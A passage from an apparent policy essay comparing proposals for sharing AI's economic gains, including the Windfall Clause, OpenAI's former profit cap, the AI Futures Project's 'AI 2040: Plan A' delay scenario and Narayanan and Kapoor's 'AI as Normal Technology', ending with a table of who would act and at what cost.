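Deciding how long support should last is harder. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes expanded unemployment insurance for its "10% scenario". If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, the proposal would shift from temporary support to replacing income for much of the workforce, perhaps through a basic income or a public investment fund. Anthropic is less certain about this second stage. Players in RAND's economic games warned that workers could be displaced too fast for existing safety nets, which is a reason to legislate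 for the first stage without waiting for agreement on the second.

### The windfall clause

Companies themselves could also promise to share the gains. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI developers commit in advance to giving away part of any profits that become extremely large compared with the world economy.

Suppose a company promises 1 per cent of any annual profit between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent of anything above that. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the company owes nothing until its profit passes $120 billion. If it ever made $2 trillion in a year, it would owe about $171 billion. If the company puts the chance of such a year at one in a thousand, the expected cost of that outcome is $171 million, which it may think a fair price for public goodwill today. Its directors can also defend the promise to shareholders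 more easily now than when the payment is due.

For the same reason, the company will be tempted to get out of its commitment if the profits arrive, as developers are when a promised pause becomes expensive. A commitment made only in a press release would not stop it. A contract with a charity that can sue would be stronger, provided it also covered subsidiaries to which the company might move its profits. Giving shares to an independent foundation at the start would be stronger still, because the foundation would already own its part of the gains. None of these arrangements would bind a government that took over the company.

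No leading AI developer is known to have adopted a full windfall clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above that to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap in its 2025 reorganization, when it wanted more capital and long before any investor had reached it. This suggests that a company may abandon such a promise because it needs money, well before it makes extreme profits. In exchange for the cap, the non-profit received shares that will be harder to take back, amounting to about 26 per cent of the company, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

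### AI 2040: Plan A

These economic policies all share out the gains from AI without changing how fast it arrives. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* tries both to share the gains and to change the pace. In their July launch post, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress that, unlike *AI 2027*, it describes what they think should happen rather than what they expect.

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence, which arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. All AI research becomes public, so governments can see what developers are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. Governments deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the others' AI hardware, a deterrent similar to the one between nuclear powers.

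Even with the delay, only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo. World output grows about 200-fold during the decade, or 70 per cent a year, and a "Citizen's Dividend" spreads the gains. The dividend has to grow with the economy, because a basic income fixed in 2030 at a fifth of average income would be worth a thousandth of average income by 2040.

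The plan assumes that companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, that no company will slow down alone, and that if the race continues, people will lose control of AI or a tiny group will control everyone else. It also assumes that governments can detect secret projects and keep the agreement for a decade.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the loudest objection is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so there is no reason to accept the burdens of a delay. A commenter on that piece objected, nearly to the opposite effect, that with millions of AI systems working at the level of top experts, somebody would produce superintelligence long before 2040. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten wanted more on what to do if AI self-improvement stalls.

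Others doubt the plan's politics. One reader of the launch post pointed out that *AI 2040* assumes American leaders will see AI and rivalry with China as a single problem by 2028, and thought a government that believed in superintelligence would simply take over the companies. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that attempting the plan would not achieve its aims and would destroy other things the critic values. One of the planners replied that they had deliberately left the international rules loose, and that public research and mutual deterrence would be a large improvement even if countries had to improvise case by case.

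The political objection seems the most serious. The Baruch Plan failed over inspection and who would disarm first, and Plan A would have to solve both problems for technology that is easier to copy than a uranium plant. Plan A at least writes out each step, which makes the weak ones easier to find.

A delay might also be expensive. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) modelled a similar choice for RAND, comparing AI that acts on its own with AI that only assists people. By 2045 the economy with autonomous AI was 3.6 times larger on average, though a few extreme simulations raise that average. The median gap in growth was 2.6 percentage points a year, which compounds to a factor of only about 1.7 over 20 years. Plan A would allow far more automation than the assistive case, so it should cost less than either figure. Sytsma also assumes that developers have already solved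 the safety problems the delay is meant to address.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of such a delay. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize work. They argue that developers must likewise turn better AI models into useful products, people must adopt them, and organizations must change how they work. Each step takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

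Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, over trying to stop a particular future. Governments would protect whistleblowers, build technical expertise, help defenders use AI to find flaws in software, and require companies to report incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers because a failure at one of them could affect everyone.

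Experience since then supports part of this. Imas, who expects AGI to transform the economy, finds the wider economy "almost remarkably unchanged" despite exponential improvement in what AI agents can do. But slow adoption doesn't protect against harm that a single user or laboratory can cause. The AI models that found weaknesses in encryption in 2026 had not been released. Resilience still helped in that case because the replacements were ready, but this depended on people identifying the danger decades earlier.

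The two camps agree on several points despite their different forecasts. In a joint article in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and others supported more transparency from AI companies and better government capacity to follow the industry. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Plan A would address some of Narayanan and Kapoor's worries about concentrated power through public research and the spread of AI among many companies, though it would not address their objection to controlling the pace.

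### Who would act, and what would it cost if nothing happened?

| Proposal | Who acts | Trigger | Authority needed | Cost if the transition never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for resources in space | Countries that sign | Space economy reaches 1% of Earth's | A treaty | Negotiators' time |
| Negative income tax | Tax authority | Each person's low earnings | A tax law | Permanent payments and somewhat less work, but also less poverty |
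| Automatic payments | Tax or benefits agency | A labour market figure crosses a line | A standing law and budget | False alarms |
| Tax on automation | Tax authority | A firm replaces workers | A tax law | Useful tools that firms do not buy |
| Windfall clause | AI developers | Extreme profits | A contract or a gift of shares | Almost nothing |
| Plan A | The United States, China and others | None fixed; its planners want a deal soon | An international agreement and national laws | Lost trade secrets, inspections and slower ordinary AI |
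| Resilience | Departments, regulators and companies | None | Mostly ordinary laws and budgets | Little, since most measures have other uses |

A finance ministry can prepare automatic payments without an agreement with China or the consent of AI companies. Its main practical task is making sure it can reach people. In 2020 the American government began depositing pandemic payments about two weeks after Congress authorized them, but only for people whose bank details it already had. Millions of others waited weeks or months for cheques and cards. Collecting the missing details would also make payments faster in an ordinary recession, so the work would be useful even if AI never displaced any workers.
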